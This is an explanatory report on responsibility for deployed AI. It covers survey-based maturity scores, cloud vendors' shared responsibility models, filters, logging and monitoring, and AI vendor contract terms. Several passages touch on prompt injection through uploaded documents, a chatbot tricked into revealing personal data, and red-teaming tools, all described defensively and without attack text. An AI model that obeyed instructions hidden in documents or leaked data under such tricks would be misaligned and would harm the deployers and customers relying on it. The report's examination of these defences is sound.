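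The severity ratings are another reason for caution. Among Infosys respondents whose companies had suffered damage, 39% rated it in the top two of seven levels, where the highest level meant a threat to the company's existence. Yet 72% of the full sample had lost less than $1 million, which is under a thousandth of their annual revenue. Reputational damage could explain some of the high ratings. Infosys warns that many of these AI projects were small and that their impact was often limited.

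### How a maturity score leads to a sale

Infosys gives the most detailed explanation of how it builds its maturity score. It chose four areas (trust, risk mitigation, data and AI governance, and sustainability), divided most of them into subtopics, and wrote one or two questions for each. Its experts decided which answers counted as "doing well". It then added up each company's points and sorted the companies into leaders, followers, beginners and laggards.

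One question covered seven safety measures: continuous monitoring, anomaly detection, testing, access controls, ethical guidelines, human oversight and checks on data quality. A company needed five to do well. A hospital with only the first four would fall short even if all four were excellent, but a competitor with no testing or monitoring would pass if it ticked the other five. Nobody would check whether the competitor's human overseers caught any mistakes.

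Only 25 of the 1,502 companies qualified as leaders, and 83% were beginners. Infosys recommends that the rest learn from the leaders, build safeguards into a shared platform and set up a responsible AI office. It then describes its own three-part product, which scans for risks, supplies technical protection and, through a part called Steer, offers consulting to help clients become leaders. Infosys is therefore selling help with meeting a standard that it wrote itself and that 98% of the surveyed companies did not meet.

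Infosys' standard isn't obviously unreasonable, since five of seven basic safety measures is a modest demand for a company worth billions. Infosys also tried to write questions with factual answers, to make it harder for respondents to flatter themselves. But EY surveyed similar companies a few months later and found them well advanced, with seven of ten measures in place on average and 85% implementing continuous monitoring of AI agents. EY's measures include communicating a set of principles, which is much easier than meeting Infosys' thresholds, so a company could easily be advanced by EY's standard and a beginner by Infosys'.

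The average score in McKinsey's survey rose from 2.0 to 2.3, on a scale where 2 means that a company is still integrating responsible AI practices and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place. The two scores don't measure quite the same thing, because the earlier model, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, had no dimension on agents. Companies score relatively poorly on agents, so adding that dimension probably held the average down, and the underlying improvement may have been larger.

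McKinsey is also more restrained, writing that these capabilities can't simply be bought and installed and that they need a combination of policies, processes, people and technology. Consultancies sell help with all four, but a company could do much of that work itself.

A single average can also hide the difference between policies and working safeguards. The Accenture and Stanford survey scored the two separately. According to Stanford HAI, scores for organisational maturity, including support from the chief executive and processes for identifying risks, rose notably between 2024 and 2025. Scores for operational maturity, which covers work such as adversarial testing and reducing bias in actual systems, lagged behind. The operational score is more useful to a deployer that wants to know whether its controls would catch a fault.

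### The claim that responsible AI pays

Firms also use survey reports to argue that controls raise profits. EY reports that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to see improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to see improved cost savings. These figures are relative, so if 45% of companies without monitoring reported better growth, about 60% of those with it would have. EY describes a correlation in its press release, but in its article it tells business leaders that moving further along the "responsible AI journey" will increase the return on their AI investments.

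An invented example shows why that advice doesn't follow. Suppose 80 of 100 well-resourced firms monitor their AI systems, and 20 of 100 other firms do. Suppose also that 60% of the well-resourced firms grow and 30% of the others do, whether or not they monitor.

| Firms | Number | Number that grow | Share that grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced, monitoring | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Well-resourced, not monitoring | 20 | 12 | 60% |
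| Other, monitoring | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Other, not monitoring | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| **All monitoring firms** | **100** | **54** | **54%** |
| **All firms not monitoring** | **100** | **36** | **36%** |

Monitoring has no effect on growth in this example, but the firms that monitor are 50% more likely to grow, a bigger gap than EY found for revenue. The gap appears because money and skilled staff lead to both monitoring and growth, which statisticians call confounding. A firm that saw only the bottom two rows might buy a monitoring system in the mistaken belief that it would lead to growth.

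Monitoring may well save money by catching faults early, but EY's comparison would look much the same if it didn't. EY surveyed only large companies, which removes some of the difference in resources, though a company with $1 billion of revenue has much less to spend than one with $50 billion. A better comparison would match firms with similar revenue, industry and use of AI, then check whether those that began monitoring did better afterwards.

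EY's figures for Singapore don't fit the global correlation particularly well. The Singapore edition of its article reports that 87% of companies there had procedures for unexpected behaviour by agents, against 80% worldwide, but only 37% reported gains in revenue growth, against 54% worldwide. One country is weak evidence, and these procedures are not the same as real-time monitoring.

Another of EY's results is harder to dismiss. Companies that lost more than $10 million had an average of 4.5 of 10 "correct controls" in place, while those that lost $1 million or less had 6.4. Larger companies probably have more controls and more to lose, so size alone would tend to produce the reverse pattern. But better-run companies might have both more controls and fewer losses for other reasons. EY also reports 30% fewer risks at companies that have defined responsible AI principles. Writing down principles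 seems unlikely to prevent that much harm by itself, and companies that have done so are probably better organised in general.

CIO Dive, a trade publication, repeated the 30% figure and wrote that responsible AI practices "offer enterprises a buffer against risks", which presents a correlation almost as a promise. It then gave advice from EY's innovation chief on how to set up guardrails.

McKinsey claims that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI have higher maturity scores and are far more likely to report that AI has added over 5% to operating profit. In its first report, McKinsey wrote that more investment "may help" maturity. A year later, it called the investment "a key enabler of sustained value creation".

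Company size is an obvious confounder in the link between spending and maturity. In Stanford HAI's breakdown of the same survey, 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more, while most of those below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Singla and colleagues find that larger companies are also more likely to have expanded AI beyond pilot projects. The link is also partly circular, because organisations score higher for having certain practices in place, and the spending pays for those practices.

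According to Stanford HAI, the spending question covered investment planned for the coming year, whereas the companies had already made the profits. If McKinsey used that question for its comparison, the spending cannot have caused the profits. Companies that have already made money from AI may feel able to budget more for controlling it.

Infosys claims that leaders in responsible AI "can expect 39% lower financial losses". Incidents cost the leaders $10,700 per AI initiative, compared with $17,600 for the others, but this comparison is based on no more than 25 companies. Followers, which met about three quarters of the standards, had the same costs as beginners. If controls steadily reduced losses, followers' costs should have been between those of beginners and leaders. Severity falls from 4.7 for beginners to 4.0 for followers, but is only slightly lower for leaders, at 3.9.

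Some of Infosys' results are less flattering. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys attributes this to these companies running more AI projects and detecting more of what goes wrong. That is sensible, but the flattering results should also be checked for other explanations. Infosys does acknowledge in its appendix that its correlations have several possible explanations.

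Incident counts are hard to interpret because better detection can raise them. McKinsey found that the companies profiting most from AI reported more harms than others, and EY attributes Singapore's higher rates of several risks partly to vigilance in identifying and reporting them. A deployer that starts monitoring properly will probably see its recorded incidents rise at first, and a manager who judges the new system by that number might cancel it.

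Infosys' spending figures also complicate the commercial case in its headline. Its respondents spend 25% of their AI budgets on responsible AI, while direct losses from incidents come to about 8%. Eliminating those losses would recover only about a third of the cost. The spending may still be worthwhile if it prevents much larger losses, or legal and reputational damage that Infosys didn't put a figure on. It may also protect customers and job applicants, whose losses aren't in the company's calculation. Infosys calls the current spending a high premium to pay, and recommends improving the controls as well as expanding them.

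Other firms make the same argument on similar or weaker evidence. PwC (2025) based its chart of "business outcomes enabled by Responsible AI" on what 310 business leaders thought were the biggest benefits organizations could gain. The leaders were giving opinions, and their own organizations need not have gained any benefit. In June 2026, KPMG used a survey of more than 1,750 leaders to link trust and governance to stronger results from AI (Lagonsin, 2026, *KPMG study links trusted AI to stronger performance*).

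### What the surveys can still show

Survey answers that make a respondent's company look bad deserve more trust than flattering ones, because people have little reason to invent them. EY found that among companies letting employees build their own AI agents, only half had a clear view of what employees were doing. It also tested executives by asking them to match controls to five AI risks. Only 12% got all five right, and chief risk officers did slightly worse than average. EY decided which answers were right and recommends training as the remedy, but the test doesn't depend on executives' opinions of themselves.

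Repeating a survey question can reveal trends even when the reported incident rate is doubtful, because a definition that misses many incidents will probably miss a similar share the following year. The share of organisations reporting an incident to McKinsey stayed at 8% over two surveys. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden jump in serious incidents among organisations like those in the sample, which included none from China, although a change of a couple of percentage points could go unnoticed in samples of this size.

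Results for the affected organisations are much less reliable. Stanford HAI reports that the share of them with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and that the share rating their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. But only about 40 organisations (8% of 500) were affected, so the 18% represents about seven answers. McKinsey reports that almost 60% had "satisfactory or negative views" of their organisation's response, but more than half of that group had chosen "satisfactory".

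The trends in mitigation, meaning work to reduce a risk, are more informative because they rest on the whole sample. The share of organisations mitigating inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%, while the share mitigating unfairness fell from 26% to 23%, a change small enough to be due to chance. McKinsey added unintended actions by AI systems to the second survey, and 44% considered this risk relevant while 29% were mitigating it. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as mitigation, so these figures show where companies say they are directing their attention. Judging how well the work is done requires other evidence, such as independent studies of testing and the harms that companies disclose in their annual reports.

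Comparing answers to the same survey question over time can be misleading if the group answering it changes. According to Stanford HAI, the share of organisations saying that responsible AI policies had improved their operations rose from 32% to 36%, while the share without any such policies fell from 24% to 11%. Among organisations that had policies, the share reporting this benefit therefore went from about 42% to about 40%. The overall share rose because more organisations had adopted policies.

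McKinsey has not published a newer version of the 51% figure. *The state of AI in 2026* still reports which risks organisations are working to mitigate, comparing the companies that profit most from AI with the rest, but it gives no figure for harms experienced. McKinsey may have asked about harms and not published the answers. The report also splits cybersecurity into two risks, so its mitigation figures for cybersecurity can't be compared with the earlier one.

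McKinsey could use its repeat respondents for a better test than any of these comparisons. The 2026 survey includes 552 people who also answered in 2025, and McKinsey used them to check its findings on job cuts. If it asked the same people about harms both times, it could see whether organisations that adopted a control in 2025 reported fewer or smaller harms a year later than similar organisations that did not.

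## How cloud vendors divide responsibility with their customers

A deployer persuaded by the surveys that it needs testing and monitoring still has to find out how much of either comes with the product. Cloud vendors address this with a shared responsibility model, which they developed for computer security and later extended to AI. This approach works well for passwords, servers and stored files, but less well for wrong answers, because an AI system's answers depend on both the vendor's model and how the customer uses it.

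### From cloud security to AI

A company with its own data centre looks after everything in it, from the locks on the doors to the staff's passwords. When the company moves to the cloud, some of those tasks transfer to the vendor, as Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* explains. How many depends on what it buys:

- With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents computers and storage and installs its own software.
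- With platform as a service, the vendor also runs the underlying software and supplies components, and the customer builds an application from them.
- With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) similarly takes responsibility for security "of" the cloud and leaves the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes firewall settings, encryption and control over who can log in. AWS reused this list in an e-book on generative AI. Under this division, Amazon is at fault if a thief takes a disk from one of its buildings, while a bank is at fault if it leaves a folder of customer records open to the public. Anyone who checks the settings afterwards can see that the bank left the folder open.

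In its AI version, Microsoft keeps the three ways of buying and adds three layers. The tasks in the table come from *Secure and Govern AI and Agents with Microsoft Agent 365*, a conference presentation by two Microsoft employees (Ke and Jahnke, 2026).

| Layer | What it covers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI platform | The model and the computers that run it | Model safety, tuning, training data |
| AI application | The software through which people reach the model | Design, plugins, safety systems |
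| AI usage | What people do with the application | User training, access, data security |

Microsoft runs the platform and application layers of finished software such as Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, customers who buy a platform choose the model, write its instructions and build the application's safety systems, while Microsoft secures the service underneath. Customers who rent infrastructure do most of the work themselves. In all three cases, the customer must set rules for using AI and oversee its use.

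AWS had not published an AI version of its shared responsibility model by May 2026, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group to which Google has contributed parts of its own security framework. The nearest equivalent is AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts uses of AI into five scopes, from an employee typing into a public chatbot to a company training its own model. The matrix helps customers identify their concerns in each scope but does not list AWS's corresponding duties.

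Google has become more specific over time about how it divides responsibility with customers. In *From turnkey to custom*, Schadler and Popova-Jones (2023) compared four ways of buying AI to building a house, adapting an existing design, furnishing a ready-built house and moving into a furnished one. They preferred the term "shared fate" for a continuing partnership in which Google also supplies tools and guidance. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) covers more than twenty security controls under two headings, "What we do" and "What you should consider".

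Google Cloud also has a shorter list of customer responsibilities for its AI platform, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). Customers must manage access, keep software up to date, secure and monitor their applications, report security incidents to Google "as necessary" and obey the law. The list includes regular testing for vulnerabilities but not testing whether the AI's answers are right.

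### An insurer buys a claims assistant

Suppose an insurer wants an assistant that reads a claim, compares it with the policy and recommends paying it, rejecting it or asking for more information. A claims handler makes the final decision. The insurer could have its staff use Copilot to summarise files and draft letters. It could have its developers connect a model on a cloud platform to its policy database. Or it could rent computers and run a downloadable model itself.

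The table combines the vendors' guidance with CoSAI's. No vendor lists watching for changed behaviour as a separate task, so that row is an inference from their other duties.

| Task | Finished software | Platform | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Vendor, for general use | Model's developer, for general use; insurer, before choosing it | Insurer, with the developer's published results as a start |
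| Test the application | Vendor, for general use; insurer, on claims | Insurer | Insurer |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Vendor | Vendor supplies filters; insurer sets them and adds others | Insurer |
| Keep logs | Vendor stores them; insurer decides for how long | Insurer, using the vendor's tools | Insurer |
| Watch for changed behaviour | Vendor watches the service; insurer watches claims decisions | Vendor watches the platform; insurer watches the application and decisions | Insurer |
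| Handle a failure | Vendor repairs the software; insurer corrects the claims | Vendor repairs the platform; insurer repairs the application and corrects the claims | Insurer, except for faults in the rented infrastructure |

Suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen. Her policy covers burst pipes but excludes floods. The assistant mistakes the burst pipe for a flood and recommends rejecting the claim.

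If the insurer uses Copilot, it can report the error and tell staff to stop using the tool for water damage. It will struggle to find out whether the fault lies in the model, the search that selected the documents, or the instructions Microsoft wrote. If it built the assistant on a platform, its developers can see which passages the model received if they kept logs, and they can try the same claim on another model. If it has its own copy of the model, it can rerun the same version and examine every step, but it needs staff who know how.

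A handler still has to notice the mistake in all three cases, and the customer will expect the insurer to pay. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a passenger $812.02 because its chatbot misdescribed its bereavement policy. An insurer's contract with its vendor would determine what it could then recover.

CoSAI wrote its framework partly to stop the arguments that follow an AI failure, in which the model's developer blames the configuration, the cloud vendor blames the customer and the customer's developers blame the model. CoSAI wants each component to have exactly one accountable party. In the framework's main example, an attacker tricks a customer service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks, the cloud vendor for keeping customers' systems separate, the application's developer for limiting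 what the chatbot can reach, and the deployer for deciding which data it may use. An insurer that builds on a platform is both the application's developer and the deployer.

This is a useful way to investigate a leak, but CoSAI doesn't apply it consistently. Its summary table labels the application layer on rented infrastructure as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", which contradict each other under CoSAI's own definitions.

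CoSAI also considers how much a system does without human approval, which Microsoft's diagram leaves out. When a person approves each plan, CoSAI places accountability for an agent's behaviour mainly with the application's developer. When the agent acts alone and people handle only exceptions, the agent platform's supplier shares that accountability. An insurer that lets its assistant pay small claims automatically might therefore expect more from its vendor. But CoSAI advises customers to write this accountability into contracts for fully autonomous agents, since a framework alone does not bind a vendor.

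### Where the comparison with security breaks down

Much of the original model carries over to AI. Microsoft states that Copilot can access only the files its user can already open. If a trainee at the insurer can use it to find other people's medical reports, the insurer has probably set the folder permissions badly. Each party has the tasks it is better placed to do, since Microsoft can't know who should read which reports and the insurer can't patch Microsoft's servers.

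Responsibility for wrong answers is harder to divide. Rewriting one sentence of the assistant's instructions could change which claims it rejects, and so could replacing the model. The insurer's developers might do the first. Each party could test its own part and find nothing wrong, and the combination could still fail. Microsoft recognises that users greatly influence a generative system's output, and concludes that customers should put more emphasis on user behaviour and accountability. It would be just as reasonable to conclude that somebody must test the model and its use together. In the first two columns of the table, only the insurer can do that for claims.

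A blog post from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and governance professionals, compares the model's developer to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealer and the customer to a driver. In this comparison, the customer must check that the output is accurate and take responsibility for it. That is fair for someone who uses a chatbot recklessly, but less fair to a careful claims handler. A driver can usually feel the brakes failing, but the handler can't tell from a fluent summary alone that it leaves out a clause.

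The vendor can also change the service while the customer is using it. This is usually welcome for security, and Curry and Beanish note that Google patches its managed AI services automatically. But a change to a model can alter the decisions that rest on it. An insurer could check for this by running 500 settled claims through its claims assistant every month. If wrong recommendations rose from 20 to 40, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 claims, a rise from two to four would be weak evidence of a change.

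Customers also need to know when their responsibilities change. Securosis, a security research firm, criticised AWS for introducing new models together with new data retention on Bedrock, its AI platform, without warning. A single command could switch the data retention setting for a customer's whole account. Securosis accepted that the setting was the customer's responsibility, but argued that lawyers and compliance staff needed time to consider it.

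Cloud customers have never been able to inspect much of what they buy, so they rely on outside auditors to certify the vendor's security. Microsoft and Google also hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, but these don't show whether Copilot interprets an insurance policy's flood exclusions correctly. The risks CoSAI lists for finished software include limited visibility into the model's behaviour, dependence on the vendor's safety systems and vendor lock-in. McKinsey's text on AI trust doesn't mention the danger of lock-in.

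Personal data is harder to delete once a model has been trained on it. If an insurer has trained a model further on its claims files and a claimant asks the insurer to erase her data, deleting her file from cloud storage is not enough. According to AWS, the only fully effective remedy is to remove the data from the training set and train a new version of the model, which can be very expensive. AWS suggests leaving personal data out of training and supplying it to the model only when a task needs it.

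### Microsoft's advice to start with Copilot

Under the heading "Configure before customize", Microsoft recommends finished products such as Copilot for an organisation's first and all later uses of AI, which it says minimises the responsibility and expertise the customer must provide. It advises customers to move to a platform only if the finished products don't meet a specific need, and to build their own models only if they have deep expertise in data science, security, privacy and ethics.

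There is a good safety argument for this. If an insurer with no AI engineers built its own assistant, it would have to connect the assistant safely to the claims database, choose filters and defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Microsoft has specialists for this work. Its independent AI Red Team attacks the products it considers high-risk before release, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), and product teams generally test the others themselves. When Microsoft fixes a fault in Copilot, the fix also benefits customers who could not have found the fault themselves.

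Microsoft also has a clear commercial reason to recommend Copilot, its own product, and is developing versions for each of its main office and programming tools. AWS, which rents out tools for building applications, says instead that customers may need to build their own application for tasks such as summarising sensitive business data or automating internal processes. Each vendor recommends something close to what it sells. Both could be giving sound advice to different customers, but an insurer that read only one would get a narrower view of its options.

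Microsoft's advice also conflates two meanings of responsibility. Buying Copilot leaves the insurer with fewer technical tasks but the same obligations to its policyholders. Microsoft itself says that customers using finished software must make sure that people review the outputs and use them appropriately, and must work out which laws apply. The insurer must therefore still catch mistakes, with fewer means of explaining or preventing them.

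The advice is sensible for drafting emails, but whether it suits claims decisions depends on the insurer's staff. An insurer with competent developers may be safer with a narrow application that it has tested on thousands of its own claims than with a general assistant that nobody has tested on claims. An insurer without them might do best to keep AI out of claims decisions for now, an option Microsoft doesn't mention in this advice.

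Ke and Jahnke's presentation shows how a vendor can turn the customer's share of the work into another sale. Ke is a product marketing manager whose job, in her own description, includes shaping Microsoft's "Security and Governance narrative" for Copilot and for Agent 365, a product for managing agents. They follow their slide on responsibilities with one saying that trust starts with security, then spend most of the presentation on Microsoft products that provide it. Their checklist for deploying Copilot marks the licence each step requires. For example, reviewing employees' prompts and Copilot's responses for risky activity requires Microsoft's E5 licence or its Purview suite.

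The two people presenting Microsoft's security products for agents include overreliance in their list of threats, but they organise the products around four other problems: uncontrolled numbers of agents, data leaks, attacks and regulation. This fits the prediction that sellers will give more attention to risks their products address, although people presenting security software would probably talk mostly about security anyway.

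### Filters and logs

Microsoft's Azure platform applies content filters to most OpenAI models by default. These filters check both prompts and responses, and block hate, violence, sexual material and self-harm of at least medium severity. They also look for users' attempts to get round the model's restrictions and for copyrighted text or code in its responses. Microsoft says content filtering is unavailable for some other models on Azure.

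Google relies more on the model. Google always blocks some content, such as child sexual abuse material, but according to Google Cloud the adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content are off by default. Google's *Safety settings* attributes this default to "the model's inherent safety". Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that Google returns no metadata from a filter that is off. The customer therefore can't use that filter to count borderline responses.

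The two platforms have different defaults, but stricter filters aren't always better. A claimant's detailed account of an assault could set off a violence filter, and the insurer would then have to process the claim another way. Language also matters, because Microsoft trained and tested its filters for the four main categories in eight languages. It tells customers to do their own testing in every case, and an insurer with many Polish customers has particular reason to, since Polish is not among the eight.

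The default text filters don't detect wrong decisions, and the letter rejecting the burst pipe claim contains no hatred, violence or copyrighted text for them to catch. The defaults for text models list attacks by the user but not instructions hidden in a document. A dishonest claimant could put such instructions in an uploaded repair bill, so the insurer would need to check whether it was protected against these too. Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* advertises a tool for both kinds of attack.

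The platforms often leave logging off by default. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock does not record prompts and responses until the customer turns logging on, and even then the logs omit calls made through some of its connections. Google's AI platform doesn't log prompts and responses by default either, except to detect abuse, according to Curry and Beanish. Copilot stores them in the user's mailbox, and the customer decides how long to keep them.

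Privacy is a good reason to leave logging off, because claims contain medical and financial details and every stored copy could leak. But an insurer has to decide whether to log before it knows what will go wrong. If it starts logging in May and discovers the burst pipe error in June, it can't find similar errors from March.

### Testing and monitoring tools

The vendors sell or give away a growing range of testing tools. Google's can score a model's answers against a list of criteria, compare two models side by side and look for bias. Its security consultancy, Mandiant, charges to attack a customer's AI application to find weaknesses. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes an agent that helps find risks, a tool called RAMPART that turns the results of simulated attacks into repeatable tests, and other tools for checking agents against a company's own policies. Microsoft says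 organisations must also observe and test systems in use and step in when necessary.

Microsoft's own automated testing gives an idea of how such tools work. One AI model plays a hostile user and sends messages to the system under test. Another judges each exchange, following instructions written by human experts. Microsoft compares these judgments with people's and adjusts the instructions where they differ. The method can cover far more conversations than human testers could read.

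The insurer could use similar tools to score its 500 settled claims, but it would have to supply the claims, the correct decisions and a limit on errors. A generic test for abusive language won't show how often the assistant misreads an exclusion. Microsoft, which has since expanded its tools, acknowledged in April 2025 that scientifically valid methods for evaluating generative AI were "nascent" and that many widely used tests translated poorly to real settings.

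Product pages can make the tools sound more complete than they are. Microsoft advertises software to "identify and correct generative AI hallucinations" and ensure that outputs are reliable. One measure it uses is groundedness, or how closely an answer matches the source documents. Checking for groundedness would catch an invented clause, but it could miss a letter that accurately quotes last year's policy to a customer who has since renewed on different terms, because the letter matches the document the system found.

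Monitoring tools have a similar gap. Google's agent-hosting service automatically reports requests, errors, response time and computing use. These figures could all stay normal even if the insurer's assistant began rejecting twice as many valid claims. The insurer could add its own measures, such as the share of claims rejected each week, but a rise might also come from a change in the weather or a new kind of policy. Somebody would have to read a sample of the claims to find the cause.

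It is also unclear whether such errors are the vendor's incidents or the customer's. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in the Bedrock service itself, and customers respond to those on their side. Neither description obviously covers a model that has become worse at reading policies while Bedrock is running normally and nobody has broken in. The insurer will probably have to investigate first, since it has the claims.

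Some harms can't be measured from the software's records alone. To test for bias by comparing rejection rates between groups of customers, the insurer needs to know who belongs to which group and which rejections were wrong. The logs may show that a handler approved a recommendation within ten seconds, but not whether she would have spotted an error in it. A customer who believes a mistaken rejection letter may never complain, so her claim will look correctly rejected. To find cases like hers, the insurer would have to ask experienced handlers to reassess a random sample of rejected claims without seeing the assistant's recommendations.

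## What contracts and investor filings say about the same risks

How much the insurer can recover from its vendor for the burst pipe mistake depends on their contract, because a responsibility diagram isn't legally binding. Contracts are also a useful check on sales material. Vendors' lawyers word them carefully because a careless promise in a contract can cost a vendor much more than a careless sentence in a brochure usually does.

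### Warranties, indemnities and liability caps

A warranty is a promise about the product. If a vendor warrants that its assistant will work as documented, and the manual lists reading scanned forms as a feature, an insurer that bought it has a claim when the assistant produces gibberish from those forms.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider makes a claim against them. If a newspaper sues the insurer because the assistant reproduced an article, a vendor that has given the insurer a copyright indemnity pays the legal fees and any damages.

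A liability cap is the most that one side can owe the other, however large the loss.

Neither kind of promise probably covers the burst pipe case. A manual is unlikely to guarantee that the assistant will read every exclusion correctly, and the customer's complaint isn't about copyright.

### How AI contracts differ from ordinary software contracts

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with ordinary software-as-a-service contracts, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies technology contracts for fairness.

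| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor may use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

A vendor must obey the law whether or not its contract promises that it will. The promise lets the customer claim under the contract when the vendor's breach causes a loss, instead of waiting for a regulator to act.

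Mack doesn't name the vendors or say how many AI contracts were in the sample. If there were 50, the seven-point gap in vendors' liability caps could easily be due to chance, but the 25-point gap in documentation warranties could not. Vendors cap their liability in most software contracts, so the caps are weak evidence that they regard AI as especially dangerous. The missing warranties are more distinctive of AI contracts.

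The contract percentages also weight a start-up with ten customers the same as OpenAI. Only 33% of the AI vendors in the sample indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but OpenAI and Anthropic both do for business customers. Neither trains its models on those customers' content by default. A company that buys from a large developer may get better terms than the table suggests.

Two lawyers at the firm Goodwin, writing for the privacy association IAPP, say model developers offer standard terms to individuals and small businesses, enterprise terms to larger ones, and negotiated deals to only the largest. Customers who pay more can get higher caps. Public terms are therefore a good guide to what a mid-sized insurer will sign, but not to what a global bank has agreed in private.

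### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | No promise | No promise |
| Match with documentation | No warranty | Warranted "in all material respects" |
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
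| Exempt from the limit | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees |
| Who judges whether an answer is fit to use | Customer | Customer |

Both companies thus leave it to the customer to catch wrong answers, whatever they promise about reliability in their marketing. Anthropic also requires customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. An airline that runs a chatbot on Claude would meet this requirement by warning its passengers, but a court might still make the airline pay a passenger who had believed a wrong answer.

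The same gap appears in products for particular professions. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, but its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, exclude diagnosing or treating patients from the intended uses of its services. Under these terms, clinicians must verify the healthcare version's output and must not rely mainly on it for decisions about a patient. A hospital could still sensibly use the product for letters or for summarising guidelines, but one that bought it to help with diagnosis would be relying on it for a use OpenAI has disclaimed.

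Microsoft similarly advertises software to correct hallucinations and make outputs reliable, but according to Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, the company's terms do not guarantee that Copilot's outputs are accurate or suitable for making decisions.

Some smaller clauses affect monitoring and incident reporting. Customers must tell Anthropic promptly if someone has broken into their account, and OpenAI has a similar rule about unauthorised access. Neither rule covers an answer that harmed somebody. OpenAI also promises to notify customers of an update that materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An insurer that reruns its 500 settled claims once a month would probably miss that deadline, so it would need a test it could start on the day the notice arrived.

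### A $4 million loss under a $500,000 cap

Suppose a retailer pays a vendor $500,000 a year for an agent that sets prices. A fault in the vendor's service makes the agent sell stock far too cheaply for a month, and the retailer loses $4 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the retailer can recover at most $500,000 and must bear the other $3.5 million.

The retailer may well recover less. Both developers' terms generally exclude lost profits, so if those make up $3.7 million of the loss, the retailer can claim only the remaining $300,000. It must also show that the vendor broke a promise or was otherwise legally at fault, or it gets nothing. This is difficult to show when the vendor supplies the agent's decisions "as is".

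A cap linked to fees also does not depend on how much the customer could lose. If competition halves the price of the agent, the cap falls to $250,000, even though the retailer's stock is worth as much as before.

Vendors have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. A vendor can't see whether a customer paying $500 a month is drafting newsletters or approving loans worth $50 million. If it had to cover every loss, it would have to charge the newsletter writer for the lender's risk. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract software company Agiloft, told Barry that AI terms have the same basic structure as the terms businesses have accepted from software companies for decades.

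Mark Khater, who runs a strategy centre at the University of Cambridge, argues in the same article that those terms were written for tools whose operator controls the output. He advises buyers to negotiate an accuracy warranty fitted to their own use, some cover for losses from serious inaccuracies, and a requirement that the vendor disclose known problems. Barry reports that most large financial institutions have the bargaining power to get all three but are not using it.

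An accuracy warranty could do more for safety than a higher liability cap, which would only change who pays after a failure. If a vendor promised that no more than 4% of recommendations on the insurer's 500 settled claims would be wrong, both companies would have a reason to run that test regularly and agree on how to mark it.

### Responsibility for what agents do

OpenAI's standard terms make customers responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf. Customers must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. CoSAI's advice to write shared accountability for fully autonomous agents into contracts makes sense because these terms leave accountability with the customer.

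The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit. It found that providers generally give users the rights to the generated code and hold them responsible for its correctness and legality.

The tools differ more in who pays for lawsuits. Replit and Cursor require users to cover the provider's losses from certain claims, while OpenAI covers business customers against some claims about its output.

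Treude finds that these documents treat whatever an agent does as an extension of its user's intent. That is reasonable when a programmer accepts or rejects each suggested line, but much less so when an agent changes forty files overnight, because the person responsible may have read none of the changes. Treude also notes that product screens rarely remind developers of their duty to check the output, so they may see this duty mentioned only when they open an account.

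Some of the 14 documents, including Anthropic's, are consumer terms, so the study doesn't show what a large company would sign. It is better evidence of where negotiations start and of the terms that apply when an employee uses a personal account for work.

### Indemnities that depend on safety features

The most generous promise in these contracts is Microsoft's copyright indemnity, which it extended to Copilot and to the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Microsoft (2024) promised to defend customers and pay any judgment or settlement, provided that they had used its guardrails and content filters.

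For customers who build their own applications, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out the conditions. Requirements that took effect in December 2023 include these:

- The application's instructions must tell the model to avoid infringing copyright.
- The customer must test whether the application reproduces other people's material, and deal with any significant copying.
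- The customer must keep a report of the results and give it to Microsoft if somebody makes a claim.
- Applications that generate open-ended text must have filters switched on for copyrighted text and for attempts to get round the model's restrictions.

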